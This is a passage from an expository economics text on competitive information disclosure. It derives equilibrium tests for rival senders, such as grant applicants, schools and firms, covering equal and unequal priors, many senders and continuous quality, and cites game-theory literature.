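The range of posteriors also has no gaps. If neither team ever ended between 0.20 and 0.25, a posterior of 0.25 would win no more often than one of 0.20. A team would therefore replace 0.25 with 0.20, which would let it raise its other posteriors. For the same reason, the lowest posterior is 0. When there are no ties, the lowest posterior never wins, so a team loses nothing by lowering it to 0.

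The line therefore starts at the origin and rises to 1 at the highest posterior in use. W(x) is also the probability that the rival's posterior is below x, so because the line is straight, the rival's posterior is uniformly distributed between 0 and that highest value. Its mean is half the highest value and must equal p, so the highest value is 2p. For any p up to 1/2, each team's test therefore spreads the officer's posterior evenly over [0, 2p], and W(x) = x/(2p).

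With p = 0.3, the officer's belief that a project is good ranges from 0 to 0.6 after the test, so even the best possible grade raises it only to 0.6. If 600 projects, 180 of them good, take such a test, 100 end up in each band of width 0.1, and the bands contain 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 good projects, from lowest to highest. A good project wins with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 3/7, compared with 0.85 and 0.35 under full disclosure.

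No deviation pays, and the reason is the one that limited the prosecutor. Against a rival who uses the uniform test, W(x) equals x/0.6 up to 0.6 and stays at 1 above that, so it never exceeds x/0.6. The average of x/0.6 is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 for every possible test. The tests from the running example do no better against the uniform test:

- no information: 0.3/0.6 = 0.50
- pass or fail (0.6 and 0.1): 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.50
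- three grades (0, 0.5 and 1): 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43
- full disclosure: 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

A posterior above 0.6 uses up some of the average without winning more often. A team whose posterior never exceeds 0.6 wins exactly half the time against a uniform rival, whatever its test. This is a weak point in the prediction, since a team that expects a uniform rival has no positive reason to run a uniform test itself. Its reason is defensive. Wagman and Conitzer point out that the game is zero-sum, so the uniform test guarantees at least a 1/2 chance of winning against any test the rival runs. If the team runs any other test, a rival who anticipates it can win more than half the time.

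### When most projects are good

If p is above 1/2, the top of the range would have to be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. At p = 0.75, for example, it would be 1.5. A posterior of 1 is the only result that a rival cannot beat, so ties at 1 can occur in equilibrium.

Let m be the probability that each team's test leads to 1, and let the remaining posteriors be uniform between 0 and some top value c. A team at 1 beats every rival below 1 and ties with a rival at 1, so W(1) = 1 − m/2. The straight-line rule still holds over all the posteriors in use, so W(x) = kx for some slope k. A team's overall chance of winning is the average of kx, or kp, and by symmetry it is 1/2. So k = 1/2p. Setting W(1) equal to k gives

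m = 2 − 1/p.

A team at c beats every rival that is not at 1, so 1 − m = kc, which gives c = 2(1 − p).

At p = 0.75, each test gives a posterior of 1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise a posterior distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Out of 300 projects, 225 are good. The test identifies 200 of these as good with certainty, while the other 25 and the 75 bad projects all receive posteriors between 0 and 0.5.

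The line is now 2x/3. A team with a posterior between 0.5 and 1 wins 1/3 of the time, which is below the line. At every other posterior, its chance of winning is on the line. So again no test lets a team win more than half the time. A team that reveals nothing stays at 0.75 and wins only 1/3 of the time.

This equilibrium comes from a working paper, *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2012). Two schools each choose how to grade a graduate, and an evaluator gives a prize to one of the two graduates. A school whose students are mostly able reserves a few distinctions for able students, such as a perfect average or an honours programme, and gives every other transcript to a mix of able and weak students. A school with fewer able students reserves no distinctions for them, so even its best transcript may go to a weak student.

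### How much the officer learns

When p is at most 1/2, the officer picks the higher of two independent draws from a uniform distribution on [0, 2p]. The higher draw averages 4p/3. At p = 0.3 that is 0.40, so competition closes a little under half of the gap between 0.30 and 0.51. She would do slightly better, with 0.42, if both teams used the pass-or-fail study, but at least one of them would switch to another test.

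At p = 0.75, at least one project has a posterior of 1 with probability 8/9. In the remaining 1/9 of cases, both posteriors are drawn uniformly from [0, 0.5], and the higher one averages 1/3. Overall, the higher posterior averages 8/9 + 1/27 = 0.926, compared with 0.75 with no information and 0.9375 with full information.

| Prior (p) | No information | Equilibrium | Full information | Share of the gap closed |
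|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.190 | 37% |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.926 | 0.938 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 99% |

Rivalry therefore produces the most information when good projects are common. A team whose project has a 0.9 probability of being good still loses to a rival whose project is certified as good, so both teams are pushed towards tests that give proof. When good projects are rare, a team's test can produce few encouraging results, and the team gains nothing from certainty because a much weaker result is enough to win.

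### Why the teams never disclose everything

Suppose both teams disclose fully at p = 0.3. Each wins half the time, partly through coin tosses between two projects the officer knows to be bad. Of every 100 projects, Team A has 30 good and 70 bad on average. It can give one of the good ones the same grade as the 70 bad ones. This raises the officer's posterior for that grade from 0 to 1/71, which is enough to beat any project she knows to be bad. A project with that grade now wins with probability 0.7 instead of 0.35, and A's overall chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.71 × 0.7 + 0.29 × 0.85 = 0.74.

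The same move works for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A team that hides a very small share of its good projects among the bad ones wins all the contests between two bad projects instead of half of them, so its gain is close to (1 − p)²/2. At p = 0.75 the gain is about 0.03, so the incentive is weak.

This relies on t being 0. With a higher threshold, a posterior of 1/71 wins nothing, and full disclosure by both teams can be an equilibrium when good projects are common enough. The team must also be free to blur its results in either direction. Boleslavsky and Cotton study a second version in which a school has only two grades and can only inflate, so every able student gets the high grade and some weak ones may too. In that version, both schools disclose fully at any common prior of 1/2 or more.

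### Whether this is the only equilibrium

For p of up to 1/2, uniqueness has a short proof that uses the zero-sum structure. Take any equilibrium test F.

1. In a zero-sum game F must hold every rival to at most 1/2. So some straight line passes through 1/2 at x = p and never falls below W, the rival's chance of winning against F. Otherwise the rival could combine one posterior below p and one above it and win more than half the time.
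2. A rival who uses the uniform test wins exactly 1/2 against F, because neither side can do better than that against an equilibrium test. The line also averages 1/2 over [0, 2p], so W must coincide with it there.
3. F never leads to a posterior above 2p, since such a posterior would win less than half the time against the uniform test. So W reaches 1 at 2p, and the line runs from 0 at the origin to 1 at 2p. That makes F uniform.

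Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that the equilibrium is unique for two senders with any pair of priors when t = 0, among tests whose posteriors have finitely many lumps and are otherwise smoothly distributed. They published the model in *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (2015). In their 2018 article on project selection, they add the threshold and find a single equilibrium except at borderline parameter values.

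Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, allow any number of identical senders and show that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. *Competition in Information Disclosure* studies the same kind of contest and shows that an equilibrium exists even when quality can take many values. It also shows that the equilibrium is unique, except in borderline cases, when there are two senders and quality is either good or bad.

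### All-pay auctions and fixed-mean lotteries

In an all-pay auction every bidder pays his bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Suppose two bidders each value the prize at 0.6. A rival could beat any predictable bid by bidding slightly more, so in equilibrium both bid at random, uniformly between 0 and 0.6. Bidding an extra 0.01 costs 0.01 and raises the chance of winning by 0.01/0.6, which is also worth 0.01. At p = 0.3, the two teams' posteriors have the same distribution as these bids.

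A bidder subtracts his average bid from his winnings. A team has no such deduction, but its posteriors must average p, so a better result in one case means worse results in others. The slope of the line, 1/(2p), is the rate of this trade-off, and it turns the contest between tests into an auction for a prize worth 2p. Boleslavsky and Cotton also note that the limit of 1 on posteriors works like a cap on bids, the acceptance threshold works like a reserve price, and unequal priors would give the bidders unequal budgets. At p = 0.75 the matching auction has a prize worth 1.5 and a cap of 1, so each bidder bids the cap with probability 2/3.

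*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) places both games in a family where each player chooses a whole distribution of performance. In the all-pay auction the player pays the expected cost of his distribution, and in the contest between tests its mean is fixed. Whitmeyer also notes that fixed-mean contests are mathematically equivalent to contests in which each player watches a randomly drifting quantity and decides when to stop. This suggests a more natural way to run the uniform test than a study with a continuum of grades. The team collects data a little at a time, the officer's belief drifts up or down, and the team stops according to a rule set in advance in the protocol.

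Economists had already solved the fixed-mean contest for other purposes. In a 1993 article on electoral systems, Roger Myerson let candidates divide a fixed budget among voters, who each support whoever promises them more. With two candidates, each voter's promise in equilibrium is drawn uniformly between 0 and twice the average. In Sergiu Hart's "General Lotto" game (2008), two players choose distributions over non-negative numbers with given means, and the higher draw wins. Wagman and Conitzer, in a 2012 journal article, were modelling patent races and stock-picking competitions. They credit the uniqueness proof for two players to Dulleck and colleagues, who worked independently on all-pay auctions with budgets.

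These lottery games put no upper limit on what a player can draw, but a posterior is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. For p up to 1/2 this limit doesn't matter, and the solution carries over unchanged. For larger p, the limit is the only reason for the lump of probability at 1.

### What commitment has to cover

The officer gets from 0.30 to 0.40 only if she can trust the protocol. Boleslavsky and Cotton show that if she sees the grade but not the grading policy, she stays at 0.30. If she believed that A used the uniform test, A could give its project the top grade whatever the data showed, and her belief would be 0.6 every time. Because she can work this out, she learns nothing from the top grade.

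Their defence is that evaluators can usually find out how a sender grades. They mention a recommendation that the University of North Carolina print its grade distribution on its transcripts, and a warning about colleges that had let grades inflate. If a sender can prove his policy but may also withhold it, the evaluator can assume the worst of any sender who withholds it, so every sender reveals it. Banerjee and colleagues defend the premise similarly for firms that test their own products. A buyer who can't run the test may still be able to check that the firm followed its published procedure. They accept that real senders can commit only partially.

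Frechette (2017) presented an experimental design that varies how committed a sender is to his plan. The sender announces a plan, and after learning the truth he may secretly revise his message. The announced plan determines the message with probability ρ, and the revision determines it otherwise. The game is cheap talk when ρ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion when ρ = 1.

The prosecutor always incriminates when he can revise. If ρ = 0.8, he can announce an investigation that incriminates only 2 in 7 of the innocent. Together with his revisions, this incriminates 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7 of them, so the judge's posterior is 1/2 and he still gets his 60 convictions. He can preserve the single-sender result in this way as long as ρ is at least 4/7. Below that, even a plan that never incriminates the innocent cannot offset the revisions, and the judge acquits everyone.

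With two teams, each must also commit to stop testing. Suppose the results are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. A is certain to lose, but if it may run another study, it can design one that reaches 0.51 with probability 0.2/0.51 = 0.39. B would then want another study too. In the model, both teams test once, at the same time, and the officer decides immediately.

Without a deadline the officer could lose everything she gained. Suppose both teams start at 0.3 with no studies, and A runs one that leads to 0.6 or 0 with equal probability. If A reaches 0.6, B can run the same study and draw level half the time. A then wins with probability 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 it had by doing nothing. Smaller steps reduce A's chance by less, but they still reduce it, so neither team wants to begin and the officer stays at 0.30. Koessler and colleagues (2022) studied contests in which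 two senders can keep releasing results. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the senders disclose everything they are going to disclose in one round, unless something limits their choice of tests. When the priors are equal, they may disclose nothing in that round. A grant programme with a closing date has the deadline the model requires, but a firm choosing between two suppliers over several months may not.

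### What the senders know and what they can test

The teams also have to choose their tests before they know their own quality. If they knew it, good teams would abandon the uniform test. A good project wins only 2/3 of the time under that test, but a fully revealing study would raise the officer's belief that the project is good to 1 and win every time, whatever she inferred from the team's choice. She would then recognise the bad teams because they hadn't switched. With two fully informed teams, she would end at 0.51. Jonas Hedlund found a related result in a 2017 article on a single privately informed sender. In the equilibria that survive a standard refinement, either the choice of test reveals what the sender knows or the test itself reveals the whole truth.

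So the officer gains when this premise fails, provided that fully revealing tests exist. The usual defence of the premise is that it is often accurate. For example, a team commissions a pilot study because it doesn't know whether its idea works. Banerjee and colleagues give the examples of a firm whose batches vary and a head hunter who vouches for other people.

The model also assumes that a team can't hide a result. This assumption matters little if the officer knows that a study took place, because she can treat silence as the worst possible result. Boleslavsky and Cotton cite work by Gentzkow and Kamenica on conditions under which compulsory disclosure makes no difference to the outcome. The assumption matters more if she doesn't know about the study. Suppose that a team may run the pass-or-fail pilot up to three times and report only a pass, and that the runs err independently. A good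 project then gets a pass with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.54 instead of 0.23. An officer who sees a pass and thinks there was only one run puts the probability that the project is good at 0.6, when it should be 0.44. Repeated testing is harmless if the team reports every run. Wagman and Conitzer make the equivalent point about gamblers, that any finite plan of fair bets amounts to one fair bet.

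Finally, each team tests only its own project. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can increase or reduce disclosure, depending on which tests each sender can run. If each sender could reveal everything, full disclosure by both would always be an equilibrium, because neither could hide what the other revealed. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that this is typically the only equilibrium when the senders' interests are directly opposed. In the grant contest, a trailing team would have the same incentive to reveal everything. At 0.2 against 0.5, A loses for certain, but if it could reveal the truth about both projects, it would win with probability 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

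Boleslavsky and Cotton reply that the two assumptions suit different situations. In a criminal trial, both the prosecution and the defence present evidence about the same question. Grant applicants usually send evidence about their own proposals and have neither the access nor the data to pilot someone else's.

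## More senders and more levels of quality

Suppose a third team applies for the grant, also with a prior of 0.3, while the other two keep the uniform test, which spreads the officer's posterior evenly between 0 and 0.6. With a posterior of x, the newcomer beats both rivals with probability (x/0.6)², so it wins only a quarter of the time at 0.3 and always wins at 0.6. If it runs a study that leads to 0.6 half the time and to 0 otherwise, it wins half the time, compared with a third of the time if it also used the uniform test.

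With two teams, the uniform test worked because it made a rival's chance of winning linear in the rival's result, so the rival could not do better with another test. With three or more teams, the chance of beating all the others at once has to be linear, which requires a more informative test.

### The equilibrium with n senders

Suppose that all n teams use the same test, and let F(x) be the probability that the test leaves the officer with a posterior of x or below. A team with posterior x beats its n − 1 rivals with probability W(x) = F(x)^(n−1). The two-team arguments about splitting grades, merging them and closing gaps still apply, because they depend only on the shape of W. So W is again a straight line from the origin, W(x) = kx, over all the posteriors the test can produce.

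By symmetry each team wins with probability 1/n. A team's overall chance of winning is also the average of kx, which is kp, so k = 1/(np). Setting F(x)^(n−1) equal to x/(np) gives

F(x) = (x/(np))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and np.

The line reaches 1 at np, the highest posterior in use. No posterior can exceed 1, so the formula works only if p is at most 1/n, which means the officer expects at most one good project among the n. A team gains nothing by switching to another test, because W(x) never exceeds x/(np), which averages 1/n for every test.

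With three teams and p = 0.3, the posteriors run from 0 to 0.9. To compare this test with the two-team one, put 900 projects through each, 270 of them good, and sort the projects by posterior into three groups of 300:

| Group | Good projects, two-team test | Good projects, three-team test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest posteriors | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 90 | 70 |
| Highest posteriors | 150 | 190 |

If p is above 1/n, some probability m must sit at a posterior of 1, as it did for two teams when p was above 1/2. At least one team reaches 1 with probability 1 − (1 − m)^n, and one of the teams that do so wins. Each team's share of these wins is 1/n. A team reaches 1 with probability m, so once there it wins with probability [1 − (1 − m)^n]/(nm). This has to lie on the line, whose height at 1 is 1/(np), and therefore

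m = p[1 − (1 − m)^n].

The value m = 0 always solves this equation but would require a top posterior above 1, so the positive solution applies. The other posteriors run from 0 to some value c. A team with posterior c wins unless a rival has posterior 1, so its probability of winning is (1 − m)^(n−1) = c/(np), which gives c = np(1 − m)^(n−1).

Hulko and Whitmeyer (2017), in *A Game of Random Variables*, prove both formulas for n players who each choose a random variable with the same given mean, where the highest draw wins. In their opening example, manufacturers whose goods have the same average quality choose only how consistent to be. They show that the game is equivalent to a contest between tests when quality is either good or bad, and that its symmetric equilibrium is unique.

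With two teams, the uniform test guaranteed a team half the wins whatever test its rival ran. The three-team test offers no such guarantee. Suppose A uses it at p = 0.3, B runs a study that leads to 0.9 a third of the time and to 0 otherwise, and C reveals nothing and stays at 0.3. A wins only if B is at 0 and A is above 0.3, which has probability 2/3 × 0.423 = 0.28. B still wins 1/3 of the time, and C wins 0.38. Neither B nor C would gain by deviating alone, but together they reduce A's share of the wins. So a team with two rivals has less reason to choose the equilibrium test than a team with one, and the prediction depends more on each team expecting all the others to choose that test.

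### More draws and better tests

The highest of n posteriors averages n²p/(2n − 1) when p is at most 1/n. When p is above 1/n, the officer sees at least one posterior of 1 with probability m/p, and otherwise the highest posterior averages cn/(2n − 1). For four teams at p = 0.3, the overall average is 0.402 + 0.598 × 0.467 = 0.681.

| Teams (n) | Chance of a posterior of 1 (m) | Highest posterior below 1 | Officer's payoff | With full information | Share of the gap closed |
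|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 48% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.657 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.1205 | 0.82 | 0.681 | 0.760 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 0.60 | 0.788 | 0.832 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.290 | 0.14 | 0.970 | 0.972 | over 99% |

In absolute terms, she loses slightly more from the teams' concealment with three applicants (0.117) than with two (0.110). The loss starts to shrink only when a fourth applicant is added.

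A new applicant helps her by adding a project to choose from and by making every team's test more informative. If three teams applied but kept the two-team test, she would expect 0.45, the average of the highest of three draws between 0 and 0.6. She would also expect 0.45 if only two teams applied but both used the three-team test. Each change alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.14, because a more informative test helps more when there are more projects to compare.

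| n | n teams, two-team test | Two teams, n-team test | n teams, n-team test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.681 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.788 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.509 | 0.970 |

Neither effect alone could help her much. The two-team test never produces a posterior above 0.6, so she could not get above 0.60 with it, however many teams applied. With only two teams, she cannot get above 0.51, however good their tests are.

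This also changes the value of an extra applicant. If the officer could see every project's quality, the third applicant would add 0.147 to her payoff and the fourth would add 0.103. When the teams choose their own tests, the third and fourth each add 0.14. An officer who limits applications because she expects quickly diminishing returns may therefore set the limit too low.

### The limit of many senders

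In Schmidbauer's cheap-talk model, senders become less honest as rivals join. By contrast, Au and Kawai prove that identical senders who commit to tests disclose more aggressively as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. Hulko and Whitmeyer find the same pattern, with m rising and c falling as n grows. Because (1 − m)^n vanishes and m tends to p, in the limit every good project has a posterior of 1 and every bad one a posterior of 0. At p = 0.3, the probability that a good project reaches a posterior of 1 is 0.40 with four teams, 0.68 with five and 0.97 with ten.

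When quality is only good or bad, the teams never quite reach full disclosure, because a team still gains by hiding a few good projects among its bad ones, as it did when there were two teams. The gain is close to (1 − p)^n × (n − 1)/n, since the team wins every contest in which all n projects are bad, instead of one in n. At p = 0.3 the gain is 0.245 for two teams, 0.18 for four and 0.025 for ten.

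The theorem also holds p fixed while n grows. A foundation that advertises more widely may attract weaker applicants, and then the number of good projects matters more than the size of the field. With 100 teams and a prior of 0.01, p is exactly 1/n and she expects one good project. No project ever reaches 1, and her payoff is 0.503, compared with 0.634 under full information. In a large field, a good project reaches 1 with probability 0.80 if there are two good projects on average, and with probability 0.94 if there are three.

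### Tests that can only merge qualities

Now suppose quality can be any number between 0 and 1. F now stands for the distribution of quality, which is the same for every team, and G for the distribution of the officer's belief after the test. The officer still wants the highest expected quality, so the only thing that matters about a test result is the average quality of the projects that would produce it, the *posterior mean*. When quality is either good or bad, the posterior mean is the probability that the project is good.

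Until now a team could choose any distribution of posteriors with the right average. With many levels of quality it has less freedom, because a test can merge projects of different quality under one grade but can't make them look more different than they are. In an extreme case from Hulko and Whitmeyer, every project is worth exactly 1/2, so no test can make anyone expect a different value.

The general condition is that G must be a *mean-preserving contraction* of F, which means that the two have the same average and G is nowhere more spread out. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2021) expresses this as a limit on areas: for every s, the area under G from 0 to s can't exceed the area under F over the same range. The area under F up to s is the average amount by which quality falls short of s, counting projects above s as zero. So the test can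 reduce average shortfalls by mixing better projects with worse ones, but it can't increase them. If quality is only 0 or 1, F is as spread out as possible, so G only needs to have the same average.

### When full disclosure is an equilibrium

If every rival discloses its quality exactly, a team that the officer rates at x wins with probability F(x)^(n−1). Merging two equally likely qualities changes the team's chance of winning from the average of F^(n−1) at those two points to the value of F^(n−1) at their midpoint. If F^(n−1) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the midpoint value is never higher than the average, so merging never helps and full disclosure is an equilibrium. If F^(n−1) curves downwards over some interval, a team gains by merging the qualities in that interval.

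Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky (2022), in *Competitive Advertising and Pricing*, study firms that decide how much a buyer learns about their products. Assuming that F has a smooth density, they prove that when the firms charge the same price, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if F^(n−1) is convex over the whole range of quality. They also prove that there is always exactly one symmetric equilibrium, so no other symmetric outcome is possible where the condition holds. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a convex F when the receiver has to pay a search cost no higher than any project's value.

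The qualities of the economics department's candidates are uniform, so F(x) = x is a straight line and the condition holds with only two senders. If the committees cared only about placing their own candidate but could commit to tests, the chair would learn both qualities, and the expected quality of the candidate she chose would be 2/3. If they had the same motives but could only write letters, it would be 1/2.

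Two senders are not enough when weak projects are common. Take F(x) = √x. Half of the projects are then worth less than 1/4, and the average is 1/3. The table shows what a team can expect if all its rivals disclose everything:

| Teams | Chance that a project rated x wins | Team wins by disclosing | Team wins by revealing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √x | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| 3 | x | 0.333 | 0.333 |
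| 4 | x√x | 0.250 | 0.192 |

With two teams the curve bends downwards everywhere, so a team does best to reveal nothing if its rival reveals everything. It is not an equilibrium for both to reveal nothing, since a rival whose posterior mean is always 1/3 is easy to beat. Hwang and colleagues work out the two-firm equilibrium for all power distributions, and for the square-root distribution it makes each team's posterior mean uniform between 0 and 2/3. A team with posterior mean x then wins with probability 1.5x, which averages 1/2 for any test it might run. To produce this uniform distribution, a team has to mix a good deal of weaker work into its top grades. The best third of projects are worth 0.704 on average, but the best third of posterior means average only 0.556. The expected quality of the project the officer picks is 0.444, compared with 0.333 under no information and 0.5 under full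 information.

With three teams, F(x)² = x, so a team whose rivals disclose everything wins a third of the time whatever it does. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium, but not a strict one. It gives the officer an expected quality of 0.6, the most she could get. With four teams, a team whose rivals disclose everything strictly lowers its chance of winning by merging any qualities.

When true quality follows the distribution √x on the range from 0 to 1, two or three teams choose the same posteriors as in the good-or-bad model with p = 1/3. Two teams choose posteriors uniform between 0 and 2/3. Three choose the distribution √x, which they can produce by disclosing everything. Four teams in the good-or-bad model would put probability 0.19 on a posterior of 1. No test can do this when quality follows √x, because a project has quality exactly 1 with probability zero, so four teams also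 disclose everything.

### How many senders it takes

F^(n−1) becomes more convex as n rises. Writing f for the density of quality and f′ for its slope, the second derivative of F^(n−1) is not negative as long as

n − 2 ≥ −F(x)f′(x)/f(x)²

at every quality x. If the density never falls, two senders are enough. If it does fall, the right-hand side is positive, and it is largest where the density is low and dropping steeply. Hwang and colleagues assume that the density never gets down to 0 and that its slope is bounded, which puts a ceiling on the right-hand side. For any such F, some finite number of senders is therefore enough for full disclosure.

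The number can be large. In one of their examples quality runs from 0 to 3 and its density falls exponentially, to about a twentieth of its initial value at the top. The condition then requires n to be at least e³ + 1, or 21.09. With fewer teams, but more than two, each team discloses quality exactly up to a cut-off and mixes the projects above it:

| Teams | Cut-off | Share of projects disclosed exactly |
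|---|---|---|
| 2 | none, all projects mixed | 0% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 32% |
| 7 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 14 | 2.43 | 96% |
| 21 | 2.99 | over 99.9% |
| 22 or more | none needed | 100% |

So the officer gets exact information about weak projects and vague information about the strongest ones, the ones she is likely to choose between. The cut-off exists because F^(n−1) curves upwards at low qualities and downwards at high ones.

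More generally, Hwang and colleagues show that in equilibrium the teams disclose everything over some ranges of quality and mix qualities over the others, so that G^(n−1), the chance of beating all the rivals, is a straight line there. The whole curve is convex. If it bent downwards somewhere, a team would gain by merging qualities there, and if it bent upwards where the teams were still mixing, a team would gain by revealing more. When F^(n−1) has a density that rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the exponential example, each extra sender pushes the cut-off up and makes every test more informative. The officer then gains from each new applicant for the same two reasons as in the good-or-bad case.

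Hwang and colleagues credit part of this result to Maxim Ivanov. In 2013 he showed that firms provide as much information as they can when there are enough of them, but his firms had to choose from a limited menu of tests, ranked from less to more informative. Hwang and colleagues allow any test, give the exact condition, and describe what happens when there are too few firms to meet it.

Au and Kawai's limit theorem delivers full disclosure only with infinitely many senders because projects can tie. If quality has a finite number of levels, several projects can share the lowest one. A team can then always gain by hiding a few better projects among its worst, as in the good-or-bad case, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium for any finite n. *Competition in Information Disclosure* finds that the straight-line property still holds locally for any finite number of levels. With a smooth density,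 ties have probability zero, and the last incentive to conceal can disappear with finitely many senders. The two results are consistent because a smooth distribution with nearly all its projects close to 0 or 1 has a very low density in between and so needs many senders for full disclosure.

### Thresholds, prices and simpler tests

An acceptance threshold can support full disclosure when quality is either good or bad, but it prevents full disclosure when quality has many levels. Suppose two teams have uniform qualities, the rival discloses everything, and the officer rejects anything below 0.5. A team that also discloses everything wins with probability 0.375. If it instead gives all projects between 0.45 and 0.55 the same grade, the officer rates them at 0.5 and accepts them whenever the rival is below that, which raises the team's chance of winning to 0.399. Hwang and colleagues prove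 that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the threshold falls inside the range of quality. Teams gain from pooling because the chance of winning jumps at the threshold t. With n senders and quality distribution F, the jump has size F(t)^(n−1), which soon becomes negligible as senders join, so the equilibrium still approaches full disclosure.

When firms set prices as well as choose tests, as in Hwang and colleagues' model, more information can leave the buyer worse off. With two firms and F(x) = x^0.9, full disclosure gives her an average quality of 0.643 at a price of 0.494, which leaves her 0.149. In the equilibrium where firms mix qualities, average quality falls to 0.632, but the price falls further, to 0.474, and she keeps 0.158. The tests make the products look more alike to her, so the firms compete harder on price. The effect depends on the exponent, and below about 0.71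 the price rises instead. Still, Hwang and colleagues warn in the published version that requiring firms to provide more information can harm consumers. A grant officer pays no price, so this problem doesn't arise for her.

In all these results, senders can choose any test. Banerjee and colleagues limit two firms to a pass-or-fail test with a cut-off that each firm chooses. With uniform qualities, two firms that could run any test would disclose everything, and the receiver would never pick the worse product. With pass-or-fail tests, she picks it with probability 0.23 in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 if she tossed a coin. Nobody seems to know how a third firm would change this probability, since Banerjee and colleagues say that extending their model to the choice of one firm out of several "appears difficult".

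### Which results need identical senders

The formulas with n and p in them require the teams to be identical. They rely on each team winning exactly 1/n of the time, which fixes the slope of the straight line each team faces over the posteriors it uses. If the teams differ, each still faces such a line, but the slopes differ and have to be found together.

Full disclosure can be an equilibrium even when the teams' qualities have different distributions. If a team's rivals disclose everything, its probability of winning is the product of their distribution functions, evaluated at its expected quality given what it reveals. Its own distribution doesn't affect this function, and it has no reason to conceal anything if the function is convex. Suppose A's quality has distribution function √x and B's is uniform on [0, 1]. A faces x, so it has no reason to conceal anything. B, the team with the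 better projects, faces √x and wins with probability 0.667 by disclosing everything and 0.707 by revealing nothing, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium. With a third team whose quality is also uniform, A faces x² and the other two face x√x. Both functions are convex, so full disclosure is an equilibrium.

The existence of an equilibrium depends on symmetry more than the other results do. Du, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders*, observe that identical senders always have a symmetric equilibrium, but senders with different priors may have none. They prove that an equilibrium exists if no sender's prior puts positive probability on any single quality. Projects that are either good or bad don't meet this condition, so they need a separate argument.

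Even when the senders are identical, the uniqueness theorems for three or more cover only equilibria in which all of them use the same test. With two senders, the zero-sum argument ruled out equilibria in which they use different tests. That argument doesn't extend to three, because a win that one sender loses may go to either of its rivals.

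## Senders with different priors

Applicants for the same grant rarely look equally promising at the outset. Team A, whose project looks more promising, has prior p1, and team B has prior p2.

In this section, the two senders have different priors, and everyone agrees on what both priors are. Economists also use "different priors" for people who disagree about the same project, as when A puts the project's chance at 0.6 and the officer puts it at 0.4. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* deals with that kind of disagreement, which affects how much senders expect evidence to help them. Unequal priors are also distinct from unequal biases, which made one committee more partisan than the other in the cheap-talk model but had no bearing on its candidate's quality.

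If the teams can only write letters, A wins every time. Committed tests give B a chance.

### How the weaker team competes

Suppose as before that projects are good or bad, that the officer always funds somebody (t = 0), and that p1 is at most 1/2. Much of the reasoning for equal teams still applies. Both teams use the same range of posteriors, which starts at 0 and has no gaps, because a team whose highest posterior exceeded its rival's could lower it without winning less often. Each team's chance of winning rises linearly with its posterior over this range, so its rival's posterior is uniformly distributed there, apart from a possible lump of probability at 0.

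Two equal teams could not have such lumps, but with unequal priors one team can, as long as the other never ends at 0. If the range runs from 0 to T and a team ends at 0 with probability a, its average posterior is (1 − a)T/2, which must equal its prior. A has the higher prior, so A has the smaller lump, which must be none at all. This gives

- T = 2p1, so A's posterior is uniform on [0, 2p1];
- B's posterior is 0 with probability 1 − p2/p1, and otherwise uniform on [0, 2p1].

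A therefore runs the same test it would run against a sender with its own prior. B concedes some contests and copies A in the rest. Boleslavsky and Cotton derive this as one case of their general solution.

The same construction works when p1 is above 1/2. A uses the test for two teams that both have prior p1, including its probability mass at a posterior of 1. B copies that test with probability p2/p1 and otherwise proves its project bad.

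### Priors of 0.4 and 0.2

Of 100 projects like B's, 20 are good and 80 are bad. B's test first reveals 50 of the bad ones. The other 50 include all 20 good projects, so 40% of them are good, which is A's prior. B then tests these 50 exactly as A tests its own projects, so for them the officer's posterior is uniform between 0 and 0.8, as it is for A's projects.

B's project proves bad in half of the contests, and B loses those. In the other half, the two projects look equally good, and B wins half of the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 0.25, compared with 0 if neither team tested anything. In general, this chance is p2/(2p1).

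Neither team can do better by switching to another test. With a posterior of x, up to 0.8, B wins with probability x/0.8, so any test that keeps its posterior in that range gives B a 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 chance of winning. Full disclosure can push the posterior above 0.8, and B then wins with probability only 0.20 overall. With a positive posterior of x, up to 0.8, A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.625x, because B's posterior is 0 half the time and any positive posterior beats it. A's average chance of winning is 0.75, and it would be lower with a test that sometimes proved A's project bad or raised its posterior above 0.8.

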